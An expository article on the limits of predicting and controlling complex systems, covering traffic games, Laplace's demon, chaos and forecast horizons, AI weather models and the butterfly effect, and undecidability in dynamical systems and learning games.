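# Theoretical limits on predicting and controlling complex interacting systems

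## What it means to predict or control a system

A complex interacting system is a collection of many parts, each of which responds to what the others do. Road traffic, stock markets, crowds and the atmosphere are familiar examples. A newer example is a group of AI agents, which are programs that take actions to pursue goals, often in response to other programs. Forecasts of complex interacting systems often fail, and attempts to steer them often have unintended results. Some of these failures could be avoided with more data, a better model or a faster computer, but no forecaster could avoid the others. Telling the two kinds apart requires results from physics, mathematics, computer science and game theory, fields that use "unpredictable" to mean several different things.

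### Two roads to work

Eighteen people drive to work each morning on either a main road or a side road. Each driver on the main road adds one minute to the trip of everyone on it. The side road is narrower, so each driver there adds two minutes. These minutes are invented, but *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* describes a version of this game that Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues ran in a laboratory at Bonn University, with 18 participants in each session.

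The state of a system is a complete description of it at one moment. Here it could be a list of which road each driver took this morning, and there are 262,144 possible lists. If only congestion matters, the number of drivers who took the main road is enough, and there are only 19 states. Replacing a detailed description with a few aggregate variables is called coarse-graining. It can omit information that affects what happens next. If drivers choose roads based on their memories of last week's jams, the state has to include those memories as well as this morning's count.

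A rule of change takes today's state to tomorrow's. One much-studied rule is the multiplicative weights update, which appears in both *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) and *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026). Each driver keeps a weight for each road and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After the trip, each road's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε for every unit of cost on that road, where ε is a small number, the learning rate. The slower road therefore loses more weight. In a population so large that no single driver matters, with everyone using this rule, one number x describes the state: the share of traffic on the main road. The next day's share x′ is then

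x′ = x / [x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))]

The value b is the share at which both roads take equally long, which is two thirds for the minutes above. The value a measures how strongly drivers react to a difference in travel time, and it grows with the population size and the learning rate. The share x falls when it is above b, because the exponential term then exceeds 1, and rises when it is below b. Starting from an even split with a = 3, the formula gives 0.50, 0.62, 0.65, 0.66. This sequence is a trajectory, the path a system takes through its possible states over time.

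The forecasting problem grows exponentially with the number of drivers because the drivers affect one another. When other drivers' choices lengthen one driver's trip, that driver changes what they do next, which in turn changes the others' trips. Forecasting one driver well therefore requires forecasting the rest. If travel times never depended on traffic, a forecaster could treat the 18 drivers as 18 separate small problems.

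Game theory studies exactly this kind of dependence. A game is a situation in which each participant's payoff depends on the choices of the others as well as on their own, and a strategy is a participant's plan for choosing, which may consist of a probability for each option. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. With 12 drivers on the main road and six on the side road, every trip takes 12 minutes. A driver who left the main road would become the seventh car on the side road and need 14 minutes, and a driver who moved the other way would need 13, so everyone stays put. (The roads in the Bonn laboratory had the same equilibrium, 12 and six.)

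The definition allows any of the 18,564 ways to choose which six drivers take the side road, and it doesn't guarantee that the drivers ever reach such a split. Whether they do depends on the learning dynamics, the rule players use to adjust their strategies between rounds of a game. The multiplicative weights update is one such rule. The outcome also depends on bounded rationality, since real players decide with limited information, memory and computing power. In one of the two treatments at Bonn, for example, participants learned only their own travel time each day and had to guess how long the other road would have taken.

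### Laplace's demon

The standard account of how such a system could be forecast perfectly comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* of 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the positions of everything in it, and that can analyse all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

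Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, divide the demon's powers into three: exact data (the system's true initial state), the exact law (the true rule by which the state changes), and unlimited computation (the ability to work out any later state from any starting state arbitrarily fast). For the two roads, the demon would know where every driver went, what every driver remembers, and exactly how each one turns experience into a choice, and it could run the calculation arbitrarily far ahead.

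*Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) argues that Laplace meant his demon as a straw man, not as a boast about physics. Laplace's text supports this reading. He wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, then turned immediately to probability, which he considered relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. The demon is still a useful checklist, because each known obstacle to prediction either removes one of its powers or adds a requirement that Laplace did not list.

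Nearly exact data are not enough to predict a chaotic system, because nearby starting states separate exponentially (at a rate measured by the Lyapunov exponent) while the system stays within bounds. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains a further limit from quantum mechanics. On the usual reading of the theory, a quantum particle that nobody is measuring has no precise position for Laplace's demon to know. Prediction also lacks the exact law whenever a model's equations differ from those of the real system, a defect that Frigg and colleagues call structural model error. Finally, no actual computer can perform unlimited computation.

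Two further obstacles would remain even for a forecaster with all three powers. First, a class of yes-or-no questions may be undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers all of them correctly, however fast the computer. Second, the forecaster may be part of the system it predicts. Unlike Laplace's intelligence, which observes from outside, a traffic service that broadcasts its forecasts can affect the traffic. In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved impossibility results for devices that observe, predict or remember the universe they belong to. He concluded that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong even about a classical universe without chaos.

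### Practical, precision and logical limits

These obstacles differ in how much a better-equipped forecaster could do about them.

A practical limit is a failure of prediction that more data, more computing power or better models would remove. Laplace gave the example of a comet with a very long tail that terrified Europe in 1456, when nobody knew when another would come. Edmond Halley later recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body, and he predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, which took immense labour at the time, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759. The comet returned that year. Its motion had been just as regular in 1456, but astronomers now had better data, the law of gravitation and better methods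 of calculation.

A precision limit is a failure of prediction that remains for any forecaster whose measurements have some error, however small. Consider a frictionless pool table with a round obstacle in the middle, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. Two shots in almost the same direction stay close together as long as the ball hits only the straight cushions. Each collision with the curved obstacle magnifies the difference, and after several collisions the two paths no longer resemble each other. A better camera lets the forecaster predict only a few more collisions before the prediction fails. Laplace held that exact data would give the exact future. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even if this is true, approximate data do not give the approximate future once chaos is present. They add that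 people can reduce some sources of error but not all of them, since quantum effects introduce a small uncertainty.

The pool table also shows that a limit belongs to a forecasting task rather than to a system. On the same table, failing to predict the fourth collision because the camera was cheap is a practical limit, while being unable to predict collisions arbitrarily far ahead with any camera is a precision limit.

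A logical limit is a failure that remains even with exact data and unlimited computing time, because the required forecast or procedure cannot exist. Suppose a radio station must announce at seven o'clock which of two roads a driver will take at eight, and the driver listens to the station and always takes the other road. Any announcement will be wrong, however much the station knows about the driver's habits. A friend could still write down a correct forecast and keep it in a drawer, because the limit rules out only a correct forecast that the driver hears in time to act on it.

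Undecidable questions also create logical limits. Quanta Magazine points out that tornado forecasters fail because they lack data and computing power, whereas the undecidable systems that physicists have constructed could not be predicted even by someone who had both. But those systems all contain something infinite, such as a ball whose position has endlessly many decimal places, and researchers disagree about how much these limits should worry anyone who deals with finite objects.

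### Why deterministic does not mean predictable

These limits also apply where chance plays no part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly defines determinism as the claim that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. For a mathematical model, the encyclopedia's entry on chaos requires "unique evolution", which means that a given state always leads to the same history. The traffic formula above meets this requirement because each value of x has exactly one successor. The pool table meets it too.

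Determinism is a relation between earlier and later states of a system, and it involves no forecaster. Predictability depends also on who is trying to work out what the system will do. Determinism implies predictability only for a forecaster who has the demon's powers and is outside the system, so the inference fails for the pool table and for the driver with the radio.

A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. Suppose that coin tosses are genuinely random, so that nothing in the present fixes the next one. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will still lie between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent in all but about one run in 16,000. The encyclopedia concludes that, for humans and other finite agents in the world, determinism and predictability have no logical connection. The two examples are enough to support that conclusion.

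How random a system looks also depends on how we describe it. If we divide the pool table into quarters and record every 30 seconds which quarter holds the ball, the record will look highly random. If we use squares two centimetres wide and record ten times a second, the record will not look random, even though the ball follows the same deterministic path in both cases. Physicists and philosophers have not settled whether the real world is deterministic, but most limits on prediction apply either way.

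### What a forecast is a forecast of

The prediction in the coin example succeeded because it was about the share of heads instead of the next toss. A forecaster might aim at any of three targets, and a system can be hopeless to predict for one and easy for another.

The most demanding task is to predict the exact trajectory, such as which road each of the 18 drivers takes on each of the next hundred mornings. Frigg and colleagues call calculating a single later state from a given starting state a point prediction. A forecaster may instead want the probability distribution of outcomes. To calculate it, the forecaster takes a range of possible starting states, each with its probability, and applies the rule of change to all of them. The result might be a 10 per cent chance of more than 14 cars on the main road next Tuesday. Frigg and colleagues require such a probability to be sound enough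 to use for placing bets, setting insurance premiums or making public policy.

Probabilities are the usual way to handle inexact data, and they work when the system's law is known exactly. Frigg and colleagues argue that they are not reliable when the law is inexact too. They imagine two apprentices of Laplace's demon, both with noisy measurements. The senior apprentice knows the true law, so her probabilities fairly summarize what she knows. The freshman has a slightly wrong law, and his probabilities can be thoroughly misleading when the system is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes.

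The remaining target is a single property of the system's behaviour, such as "the main road never carries more than 15 cars". Sometimes this is much easier to predict than anything else. In the traffic formula, we can tell without computing a single day that if x starts strictly between 0 and 1, it stays there forever, because the denominator is always the numerator plus something positive. Sometimes it is harder. A forecaster may be able to compute the traffic on any particular day and still be unable to establish that the limit will always hold, because calculating a thousand days leaves all the later days unchecked.

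### Prediction and control

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) defines prediction in terms of yes-or-no questions about a variable's future value. For every value L, an agent must be able to consider the question "Will this variable have the value L at a certain later time?" and answer it correctly before that time. Controlling a variable means bringing about the value one wants. Wolpert shows that control, observation, prediction and memory share a mathematical structure, and his impossibility results apply to any device that has it.

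Controlling a system can be easier than predicting it in detail, because a controller can act, observe the result and act again. Suppose the city wants no more than ten cars on the main road. It counts the cars every morning, raises a toll by ten cents after any day with more than ten, and lowers it by ten cents after any day with fewer. This requires a reliable count, a toll that moves traffic in the intended direction, and corrections that take effect before a small excess becomes large. The city does not need to forecast what each driver will do months ahead. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees by responding to the room's temperature, without a weather forecast.

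Control can also be impossible even when prediction is excellent. Clairaut could predict when Halley's Comet would return but could do nothing to delay it. Laplace remarked that no one prayed for the planets to stop, because observation had long ago shown that this was useless.

Feedback still requires some prediction. The city must know roughly how a higher toll will affect traffic by the next day. If half the drivers leave the main road at the first increase and all return at the first reduction, the daily corrections may keep traffic swinging from one road to the other. The difficulty of control also depends on the target, since holding a system to one exact path is much harder than keeping it out of a forbidden region. Much of the dispute over AI alignment, the aim of making AI systems act as their designers or users intend, is about which of those two tasks it resembles.

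## How chaos limits the length of a forecast

With a better camera, we can predict only a few more collisions on the pool table, because the camera reduces the error once, at the start, while every collision multiplies it. A short formula gives the number of extra collisions we can predict.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error δ₀. The error grows at an average rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, so after a time t it is about

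δ(t) = δ₀ · exp(λt)

The forecast is useful until this error reaches the largest value its user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

The horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so dividing that error by ten always adds the same amount of time, ln(10)/λ. The twentieth tenfold improvement adds no more than the first, though it is presumably much harder to achieve. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. Tolerating a forecast error ten times larger also adds only ln(10)/λ. A smaller λ would lengthen the horizon a great deal, but λ is a property of the system, and better measurements don't change it.

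The formula is an approximation. Since λ is an average, some forecasts last longer than T and others fail sooner. The formula also applies only while the error is small, because two trajectories in a bounded system cannot keep moving apart forever.

### Thirty steps of the logistic map

The logistic map is the standard small example of chaos. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the next state is

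x′ = r · x · (1 − x)

With r = 4 the map is chaotic, and its Lyapunov exponent is exactly ln 2. This follows from writing x as sin²θ for some angle θ, which gives x′ = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it.

If errors double at each step, a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches a tolerance of 0.1 after ln(10⁹)/ln 2, or about 30, steps. A measurement a million times more precise, with an error of 10⁻¹⁶, would extend the forecast by only about 20 steps, to about 50. Forecasting a thousand steps to the same tolerance would require a starting value correct to about 302 decimal places.

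When the angle θ is written in binary as a fraction of a half turn, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left. The leading digit drops out because adding a half turn doesn't change sin²θ, so each step removes one binary digit of the original measurement. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ leaves about 33 correct digits, so after about 33 steps the state depends entirely on digits that nobody measured.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

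AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, made the same calculation for an idealised pinball machine. A ball moves without friction between three round discs arranged in a triangle and loses no speed when it bounces. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between discs is 5 cm.

Imagine two balls approaching a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. A ball whose path passes at distance b from the disc's centre hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles this difference, so they leave in directions 2dθ apart. They travel at least a distance L before the next disc, and by then the gap between them is at least

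2L · dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) · db

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes at least 2.4 cm. If one ball hit the next disc in the centre, the other would miss it.

In classical physics, the forecaster could still predict the thirteenth bounce, or the hundredth, by measuring the start more precisely. Quantum mechanics limits this because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the bounces amplify errors in velocity too. If the starting error can never fall below some minimum δₘᵢₙ, the horizon can never exceed (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δₘᵢₙ). Better instruments bring diminishing returns up to that limit and cannot extend the forecast beyond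 it.

AI Impacts puts the minimum starting error at the width of an atom and concludes that nobody could ever predict more than 12 bounces. That limit is too low if Heisenberg's principle is the only obstacle. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between precision in position and in velocity leaves an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives about 22 bounces in the horizon formula. The atom-sized error is better read as a generous estimate of what engineers could achieve with a ball and discs made of atoms. Even so, making the starting error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces, so the forecast is still limited.

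One might hope that a full quantum calculation would do better than a classical one. AI Impacts argues that it wouldn't. In such a calculation the ball is a small packet of waves, and each bounce widens the packet at the same rate at which it separates classical paths. Soon the packet covers the whole table, and the calculation gives only the odds of finding the ball in each place. (The post admits that its author had trouble finding a source that explains and proves the claim about the widening.)

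For quantum uncertainty to set a fixed ceiling on forecasts, its amplification must also continue uninterrupted from the scale of atoms to the scale the forecaster cares about. It does on the pinball table, but in other systems a layer of regular behaviour in between might average out the noise beneath it. In the brain, for example, the jitter of single molecules would never affect a person's behaviour if the firing of neurons depended only on averages over many molecules. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports evidence of both chaotic and regular behaviour at most scales, from single neurons upwards, but could not establish whether the amplification is uninterrupted. A quantum ceiling therefore has to be demonstrated separately for each system.

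### Flows with many scales

Quantum effects aside, an ordinary chaotic system can in principle be forecast to any chosen date if its starting state is known to some finite precision. In 1969, however, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some fluid flows cannot be forecast beyond a certain time, no matter how small the starting error is.

In turbulence, large whirls contain smaller whirls, which contain smaller ones still. The physicist T. N. Palmer explains how errors spread from small whirls to large ones in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. An error in whirls of one size spoils the forecast of whirls twice that size after roughly the time they take to turn over, and small whirls turn over faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

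Suppose the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days (an invented figure). Each earlier step takes 0.63 times as long as the one after it, so the preceding steps take 3.1 days, 2.0 days, 1.3 days, and so on through infinitely many smaller sizes. Together the steps take 5/(1 − 0.63), or 13.5 days. A forecaster who observed every whirl down to about a thousandth of the largest size would have a horizon of 13.4 days. Observing the smaller ones too, so that the error was confined to whirls of vanishing size, would add about three hours.

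In the logistic map, by contrast, every tenfold improvement in initial precision adds the same 3.3 steps to the forecast, because λ in the horizon formula is constant. In Lorenz's flow, errors grow faster the smaller they are. His argument would therefore rule out even a detailed forecast for one particular day three weeks away, whereas ordinary chaos rules out only forecasts of unlimited length.

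People use the name "butterfly effect" for both kinds of error growth. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), Lorenz's own image was a sea gull, and Philip Merilees, the convener of a conference session, supplied the butterfly for the title of Lorenz's talk. Many weather researchers now reserve the name for the kind with many scales, following "The real butterfly effect" (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014).

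Lorenz based his argument on a simplified model of turbulence, and it has not been proved for the full equations of fluid motion. Palmer noted that anyone who proved or disproved a finite horizon for those equations could claim a million-dollar mathematics prize. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues rather than to Lorenz's argument. The report found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather, as he later acknowledged, and so it cannot establish how long the atmosphere's horizon is.

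### Testing the limit on weather models

No one can observe the limit directly, because that would take an exact copy of the Earth with one tiny disturbance added (Selz and Craig, 2023, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). Researchers instead run a weather model several times from almost identical starting conditions and measure how fast the runs diverge.

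Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested how much longer forecasts stay useful as the differences between their starting conditions shrink. They used ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, and tried ten sizes of difference, from today's typical uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. They counted a forecast as useful until the spread between runs, measured by the energy of the differences in wind, reached a quarter of its eventual maximum. Down to about a tenth of today's uncertainty, this useful period lengthened as the formula for ordinary chaos predicts. Below that, the gains shrank, and the useful period levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

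Thunderstorms account for much of the growth of forecast errors. In simulations with very small starting errors, the pattern of clouds becomes unrecognisable within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards and into larger weather systems, reaching the largest after about two weeks.

The exact ceiling depends on the model and on the definition of a useful forecast. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which errors level off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 days in the tropics. Today's forecasts start with errors large enough that ordinary chaos still dominates on average, so better measurements would still improve them. The gap between present forecasts and the ceiling is therefore a practical limit, and only the ceiling itself might be a precision limit.

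AI weather models contain few or no physical equations and learn from decades of past weather. Their forecasts match or beat those of physics-based models on common measures. In their 2023 study, Selz and Craig tested an AI model called Pangu-Weather. When they made the starting differences a thousand times smaller, the differences still grew at almost the same slow rate. After three days, the energy of the differences was about 100,000 times lower than in ICON, a physics-based model. Taken at face value, this would mean that more accurate starting data could extend forecasts indefinitely.

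None of the six AI models in Selz and Craig's 2026 study reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit on forecast length, and others showed one only because the computation produced numerical noise. For two of the models, the rapid early growth of errors disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the calculation on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in four AI models that forecast probabilities. Errors in these models spread to larger scales, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly.

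So either the AI models are missing something or the limit is less firm than physicists thought. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give good evidence that the models are missing something. They trained networks of identical design on different selections of data from a simple chaotic system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. When trained on all the data, the networks reproduced the explosive growth of small errors, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

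Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the weather by different time steps, followed the same pattern. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, where small errors grew rapidly, much as in ICON. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call this the real butterfly effect, because even hourly data leave out most small-scale motion. In their explanation, coarse-grained data let a network learn the average influence of small whirls on large ones without also acquiring the small whirls' errors.

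If they are right, slow error growth inside an AI model results from the smoothing and is weak evidence about the atmosphere. The 9.3 days are also well short of two weeks, so Pangu-Weather's actual forecasts aren't evidence against the limit.

### Starting points chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim's 2025 study is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, another AI weather model, to run a forecast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a given date. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting estimate would reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error on day ten by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case.

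Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for 61 of the dates to fit 32 days of later weather. The resulting forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. The adjustments were typically no larger than the ordinary uncertainty in estimates of those conditions. Vonich and Hakim reason that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting conditions should have produced a useful forecast for four. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly.

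But the procedure requires data on the very weather it is "forecasting". For example, someone who has watched 50 steps of the logistic map can work backwards to roughly 50 binary digits of the starting value, then pick a start that reproduces all 50 steps, but they still cannot forecast step 70. A model can therefore match a long stretch of past data even when it can forecast only a short way ahead.

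Vonich and Hakim's own results fit this reading fairly well. Forecasts tuned on the first 14 days lost their advantage over untuned ones near day 30, about 16 days after the tuning data ended. Forecasts tuned on 32 days lost theirs around day 37. In neither case did the advantage clearly last more than two weeks past the last day of weather used in the tuning.

Another of their results suggests that a forecaster could have had little of this gain in advance. When they added the average of all 732 corrections to the initial conditions of every forecast, the error over 30 days fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from corrections specific to one date, which they had found by looking at what happened next. They say that finding such initial conditions in real time is an open problem.

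The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere's large-scale patterns for about a month from some plausible starting point. That is not trivial, because the starting point has only about 1.6 per cent as many adjustable numbers as the month of weather it has to match. But the tuned starting point might work because it is closer to the atmosphere's true state, or because its errors cancel errors in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim tried the tuned starting points in Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, so some of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

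Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tuned the model and left the initial conditions unchanged. This reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost the same as the 79 per cent they got from tuning the initial conditions. They therefore couldn't tell from the size of the improvement whether the initial conditions or the model had been wrong.

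The researchers then also tested changes to the starting conditions on Pangu-Weather, and accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. Under this rule, the new starting conditions alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31 per cent instead of 79, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather's forecasts rose from 14 to 21 per cent. These figures are probably closer to the improvement that came from better knowledge of the atmosphere, although both models were trained on the same archive and may share its errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

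### When the model is wrong

The horizon formula assumes that the forecaster knows the exact law and lacks only exact data. An error in the law, or model error, enters afresh at every step. Suppose a forecaster of the logistic map at r = 4 has a perfect starting value but a rule that adds a small error ε each time. The accumulated error doubles at each step and then gains another ε, so after n steps it is about

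ε · (2ⁿ − 1)

If ε is one millionth, the forecast is off by 0.1 after about 17 steps. Better measurements cannot help, because the start was already perfect. Model error limits how far ahead a forecast can reach, much as quantum uncertainty does, but improving the model raises the limit. Vonich and Hakim cite a similar 2001 result for weather models by Orrell and colleagues, who found that adjusting the start can compensate for a faulty model only for a limited time.

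A slightly wrong law can also make a forecaster's probabilities misleading, as Frigg and colleagues argued using the example of a freshman apprentice. The logistic map, for instance, is chaotic at r = 3.82 and wanders over a wide range of values, but at r = 3.83 it settles into a cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. A forecaster who believed r was 3.82 when it was really 3.83 would spread the probabilities over a wide range of values, most of which the system almost never visits. Averaging over many possible starting values wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run would use the same wrong law.

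The damage done by a slightly wrong model depends on the system, and the logistic map supports this as well. At r = 2.5 it settles at 0.600 from any start strictly between 0 and 1, and at r = 2.51 it settles at about 0.602. Near that resting value each step roughly halves any existing error, so an error of ε per step never builds up to more than about 2ε. The map is nonlinear at all four values of r, and the mistake in r is 0.01 in both comparisons, but it ruins the forecast in one and is barely noticeable in the other. Nonlinearity alone therefore doesn't show that a slightly wrong model is useless. One also has to know how the particular system responds to small changes in its law.

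Weather forecasters can learn how far ahead they can forecast by comparing their forecasts with the actual weather every day. There may be no such record for a system that people forecast only once, or whose rules change before the results come in.

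## Questions about a system's future that no procedure can answer

Laplace's demon has exact data, so it would avoid every difficulty that chaos creates. But some questions about a system's future cover infinitely many days, such as whether the main road will ever carry more than 15 cars. For some systems, no procedure answers every such question correctly, even with exact data. The proof starts with computer programs, which can also run forever.

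### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program halts on that input.
2. Use H to build a program D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that P halts, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P runs forever, D stops.
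3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever, and if H reports that D runs forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

D does the opposite of what H predicts, like the driver who hears the forecast on the radio and always takes the other road. But withholding the forecast from D would not help, because D contains its own copy of H and can compute the forecast itself.

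Turing's theorem implies that no fixed method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but it leaves open whether someone can determine this for a particular program. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, gave the example of a program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. Nobody knew at the time whether it would halt. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem a few years later, so we now know that the program runs forever.

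Running a program can confirm that it halts, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will. Even tiny programs can take a very long time to stop. A Turing machine, Turing's model of a computer, is a head with a few internal states that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, cite a machine with five working states that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that halts after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

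### A moving particle that computes

Moore showed that predicting the future of a single moving particle can be as hard as solving the halting problem. He encoded a Turing machine's whole tape in the particle's position, with the symbols on one side of the head as the digits of one coordinate and the symbols on the other side as the digits of another. Moving the head shifts all the digits one place, which stretches one coordinate and squeezes the other. Curved mirrors can produce this stretching and squeezing as they reflect the particle, and a finite number of them is enough because the machine's next step depends on only a few digits.

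The particle enters a particular region, A, if and only if the machine halts. "Does this machine halt on this input?" therefore becomes "Does a particle that starts at x ever enter A?" A procedure that answered the second question for every x would also answer the first for every input, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists. This is true even if x is known exactly and its coordinates are simple fractions.

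Moore's particle needed three dimensions, but *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) describes a flat, bounded table, similar to the pool table with the round obstacle, on which no procedure can tell for every shot whether the ball will ever reach a certain region. Researchers have built similar examples in other parts of physics. Quanta Magazine describes an idealised fluid, designed by Eva Miranda and colleagues, in which no procedure can always tell whether the current will ever carry a rubber duck to a given place.

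This differs from the unpredictability of chaos. In the logistic map at r = 4, each step only shifts the angle's binary digits, so we can find a digit a thousand steps ahead by looking a thousand places further along the original angle. Prediction fails only when the forecaster doesn't know enough digits. In Moore's system, the digits change as they move, and the direction of each shift depends on the digits, so even a forecaster who knows them all can't simply read the answer from a later place in the original number.

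Undecidability does not require chaos either. Nearby paths in Moore's systems typically separate more slowly than exponentially. Long-run averages are often easy to calculate in ordinary chaotic systems, but they are harder to find in Moore's. Moore showed that it can even be undecidable whether one of his systems is chaotic.

### Noise and finite size

Moore's construction needs a position with infinitely many meaningful digits, and slight random noise would erase all but the first few. Braverman (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, shows that even a little noise can destroy a system's ability to simulate a Turing machine. The noise shortens the period over which the system's path can be forecast, but it also makes long-run statistics computable, such as how often the system visits each region.

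Whether noise or robustness makes such questions decidable depends on how the terms are defined. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) lists several definitions that make it possible to decide whether a system will ever reach a given state. But it also cites Henzinger and Raskin's finding that, under another definition, major questions stay undecidable for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. Even where robustness restores decidability, finding the answer can take a great deal of computation. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds that for one class of robust systems, deciding whether one state leads to another is possible but PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works on all of them.

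Finite systems are always decidable in principle. If where people drive today fully determines where they drive tomorrow, the 18 drivers must repeat one of their 262,144 possible states within that many days, and the traffic then follows the same cycle forever. A computer could run the model until a state repeats and answer every question about its future. With 300 drivers, however, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever have enough computing power to run through that many states, but this is still a practical limit.

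Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that the undecidability results are profound but have "no implications for humans". Moore called it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and others point out that climate scientists model the ocean as a continuous fluid because they cannot follow its molecules. Wolpert is right that the theorems do not apply literally to anything in a laboratory, but the PSPACE result suggests that finite versions of these problems often still take too much computation to solve.

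### Games that simulate a computer

In an influence system, each agent repeatedly moves its opinion towards those of the agents it listens to, and whom it listens to depends on the current opinions. *The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (2012) proves that such systems can also simulate a Turing machine, although none of their Lyapunov exponents is positive. The result holds only without perturbation, as Braverman's result would suggest. Even a perfectly regular system can take a long time to repeat. One construction with n agents repeats only after 2ⁿ⁻² steps, which is about a million billion steps for 52 agents.

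Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved a similar result for players who learn. They studied a two-player game in which a table gives the payoff for each pair of actions. Both players start with the same probabilities and adjust them in the same way, so one list of probabilities describes them both. The learning rule is the replicator dynamics, a version of the multiplicative weights update in which time flows continuously instead of in rounds. The probability xᵢ of action i changes at the rate

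dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of action i − average payoff)

Actions that earn more than average become more common. This rule is a form of no-regret learning, in which a player's average payoff is, in the long run, at least as high as the best fixed action would have earned.

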